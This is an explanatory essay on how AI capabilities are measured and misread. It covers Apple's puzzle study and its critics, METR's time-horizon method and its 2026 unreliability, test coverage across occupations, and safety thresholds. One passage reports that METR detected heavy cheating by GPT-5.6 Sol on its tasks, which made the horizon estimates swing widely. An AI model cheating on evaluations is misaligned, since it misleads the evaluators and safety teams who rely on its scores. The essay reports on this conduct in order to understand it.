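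With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models (0.569) and the much weaker Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). With the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal is small. The 99% threshold puts nearly all the weight on questions the model got wrong, so the scores imply that people's average confidence on those questions was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The scores also rest on 500 sampled pairs and on predicted confidence, not on what people said about these particular models. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's. Participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model, and people who use chatbots every day may have become better at judging them since 2024.

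### Apple's puzzle experiments

Researchers and journalists can also generalise too far from a few failures. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles instead of the usual mathematics benchmarks, which they distrusted because of contamination and because testers can't make those problems steadily harder while keeping everything else the same.

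| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
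| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The models had to list every move, and a program checked whether each one was legal and whether the list reached the goal. They had up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, all the models' scores fell to about zero.

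The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, although the model then only had to follow the steps. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### The objections, and what survived

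*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published soon afterwards, argues that the experiment did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out a long answer, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. According to its acknowledgements, Claude Opus did most of the writing.

Output length was a problem for the largest towers. Twelve disks take at least 4,095 moves. If each move uses about ten tokens (an illustrative assumption), the list of moves alone needs about 41,000 tokens, and a thirteenth disk would double that and exceed the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But the models were already failing with seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, when the models still had space to continue.

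A small, steady error rate can explain more of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete a 31-move solution 73% of the time, a 127-move solution 28% of the time and a 255-move solution 8% of the time. All-or-nothing grading can therefore produce a collapse, just as it can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly. At that error rate, the model would make its first mistake within 69 moves in half of its attempts at any longer solution. Early mistakes therefore rule out a lack of space as the cause, but they are consistent with steady errors.

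A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It also made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with 10.

Shojaee and colleagues ran further tests in response to their critics. They removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, in case it was causing occasional errors, but the model's accuracy still collapsed. On Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, it solved 18% of the puzzles with the randomness and almost none without it. They also supplied the method for Checker Jumping, which models are less likely to have memorised than the method for Tower of Hanoi, but this helped no more than supplying the Tower of Hanoi method had.

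The critics were right that some of the puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs, River Crossing needs a boat that holds four people, but the original experiment provided one that held three and counted the models as failing. The revised paper leaves out those sizes. Most of the models were already failing with three pairs, so the result for this puzzle still holds, but over a smaller range. It also supports the critics' point that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves, but could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31.

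The models also could not write and run a program, which would have made the puzzles much easier. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a mathematics exam that bans software so the teacher can see what the student understands. The restriction makes sense in a test of how well a model carries out a long procedure unaided, but the result is a poor guide to what the model can do for someone who can run the programs it writes.

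The paper therefore supports a narrower claim than its title does, which is that reasoning models of early 2025 often failed when they had to write out a long, exact procedure, even if they had the method and tokens left. Its suggestion of fundamental barriers looks much weaker now that AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Critics of AI often cited Apple's paper, while people who expect rapid progress were more likely to cite a graph by METR. The graph shows each model's time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced to express AI ability in human terms.

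METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the time people needed. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, for example, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

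The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies from task to task, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

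The tasks mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and fully specified, and a program can grade them. The people METR times are new to each task, so two hours of their work is closer to two hours from a newly hired contractor than from someone who knows the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In its merge study, the estimated horizons were several times shorter when maintainers judged the code than when tests did.

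### How people use and misread the graph

The graph is used far beyond software engineering. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a major review of research on AI's capabilities and risks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. People often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

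METR at first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described this as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months, but doubling the length of a task doesn't double the ability it requires. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

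In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more general objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer, each of which represents the same amount of extra heat. A curve may therefore bend upwards or flatten out because of the scale more than the models. This is a good reason not to use any graph to judge how much better one model is than another, though a forecaster can still use the time horizon to predict which tasks a future model will complete.

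Such forecasts have sometimes been too low. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the prediction already seemed much too cautious. *METR Time Horizons* goes further, putting growth at about ten times a year (doubling every 3.6 months) and treating this as a sign that human-level AI may be about three years away.

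### Why the estimates became unreliable in 2026

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few tasks the model couldn't do. The version METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those, and the rest have estimated times.

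When so few tasks separate the best models, the method of analysis matters more. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, its estimated horizons fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for older ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the graph is a better guide to the pace of progress on these tasks than to any model's exact horizon.

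When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. R&D World reports that METR's estimate of the model's capabilities depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
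| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out those attempts removed the data for several long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Depending on which figure they saw, a reader could conclude that progress since Claude Opus 4.6 had stalled or accelerated sharply. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

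In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Work that nobody has tested

Most kinds of work have no comparable graph. In October 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help AI developers train and test their models, mapped existing tests against 923 US occupations. It found that the tests adequately covered at least some tasks in only 208 occupations, or 23%. Mercor makes money from new tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and its count depends on what it considers adequate.

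The 715 occupations without adequate test coverage probably include some work that AI already does well and some that it does badly. Without test results, people rely on whatever other evidence they have, which can lead them to unsupported conclusions. Someone impressed by AI's progress in programming may assume that it can also run a warehouse or settle a dispute between tenants. Someone else may take the lack of results as a sign that AI can't do these jobs.

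### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

The largest AI successes of 2026 came in work that a computer can check. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Claude. The problem is fully specified, and the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

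Researchers disagree about what such results imply for less clearly defined work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month by Sayash Kapoor (also part of the CRUX group), Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world.

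The best argument that the ability to prove hard theorems carries over to other work is that it requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing and when to abandon an approach. Proof-checking software can verify the finished proof, but it can't make those judgments. Someone choosing a research direction or planning a product needs the same skills. Alpöge's work with Claude is an imperfect example, because Alpöge guided the approach before Claude took over much of the work near the end. METR has also found that time horizons grow exponentially in other fields, though from very different starting points.

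AI research, which includes many open-ended decisions, also provides evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

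But part of this evidence comes from an index that combines benchmark scores, so that part can't show by itself that the gains extend to work that benchmarks don't cover. Readers also can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

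The best case against the idea that AI skills carry over to judgement is that models do much worse when testers measure judgement directly. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs fast grading, and nobody can quickly grade a choice of research direction. However, these tests cover only a few tasks, and models can improve while their work is still rated "not useful".

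*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from work at AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolated figures are not METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. They still suggest that real projects are much harder for AI than benchmark tasks that take people equally long.

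Both sides could be right about the present. If horizons for real work also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months, because five doublings multiply a horizon by 32. Ability on checkable tasks would then carry over to real work after that delay. Naam reports that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. This suggests that the delay is getting longer, but four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, so the evidence that the gap is large is stronger than the evidence that it will keep growing.

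### Decisions that rest on tests

Test results also affect what companies and governments do about dangerous abilities. Leading AI companies have published safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon or to automate AI research. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

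To show that a model is below a threshold, a company needs an upper bound on the model's ability. A benchmark can provide one only if the model reliably fails some tasks because it lacks the ability, not because of a weak harness or a small budget. In 2026, some evaluators began to argue that fixed benchmarks can no longer provide an upper bound for the strongest models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem, because a model with a 66-hour horizon might need very different safeguards from one with a five-hour horizon.

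Harder tasks would help for a while, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models may be able to do the tasks by the time the test is ready. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered still provides a lower bound on their abilities, so it can show that a model needs safeguards but can't rule out the need for them.

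Other kinds of evidence also have weaknesses. When Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on Anthropic's tests for the company to rule out one threshold, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Employees know the model well, but they are judging their own company's product, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had saved them time. Outside assessors are more independent, but readers may have to take their conclusions on trust, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

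Because the evidence will often be uncertain, the costs of the two possible mistakes matter. Let q be the chance, given the test results, that a model has a dangerous ability. Unnecessary safeguards cost D, through delays and lost uses, while missing the danger costs H. Adding the safeguards is the better choice when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × D, or

q > D / (D + H)

If missing the danger would be 99 times as costly as unnecessary safeguards, a 1% chance is enough to justify them.

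The calculation is reversed for an accounting firm that wants to let the same model file tax returns without review. If a wrong return costs the firm 99 times as much as a correct one saves, the firm should wait until it is 99% sure the model will get a return right. An uncertain test result can therefore justify treating the same model as both capable enough to need safeguards and too unreliable to work unsupervised. A test with a weak harness and only one attempt may make the accounting firm more careful than necessary, so it loses some savings. A safety team that relies on the same test may release a dangerous model without safeguards.
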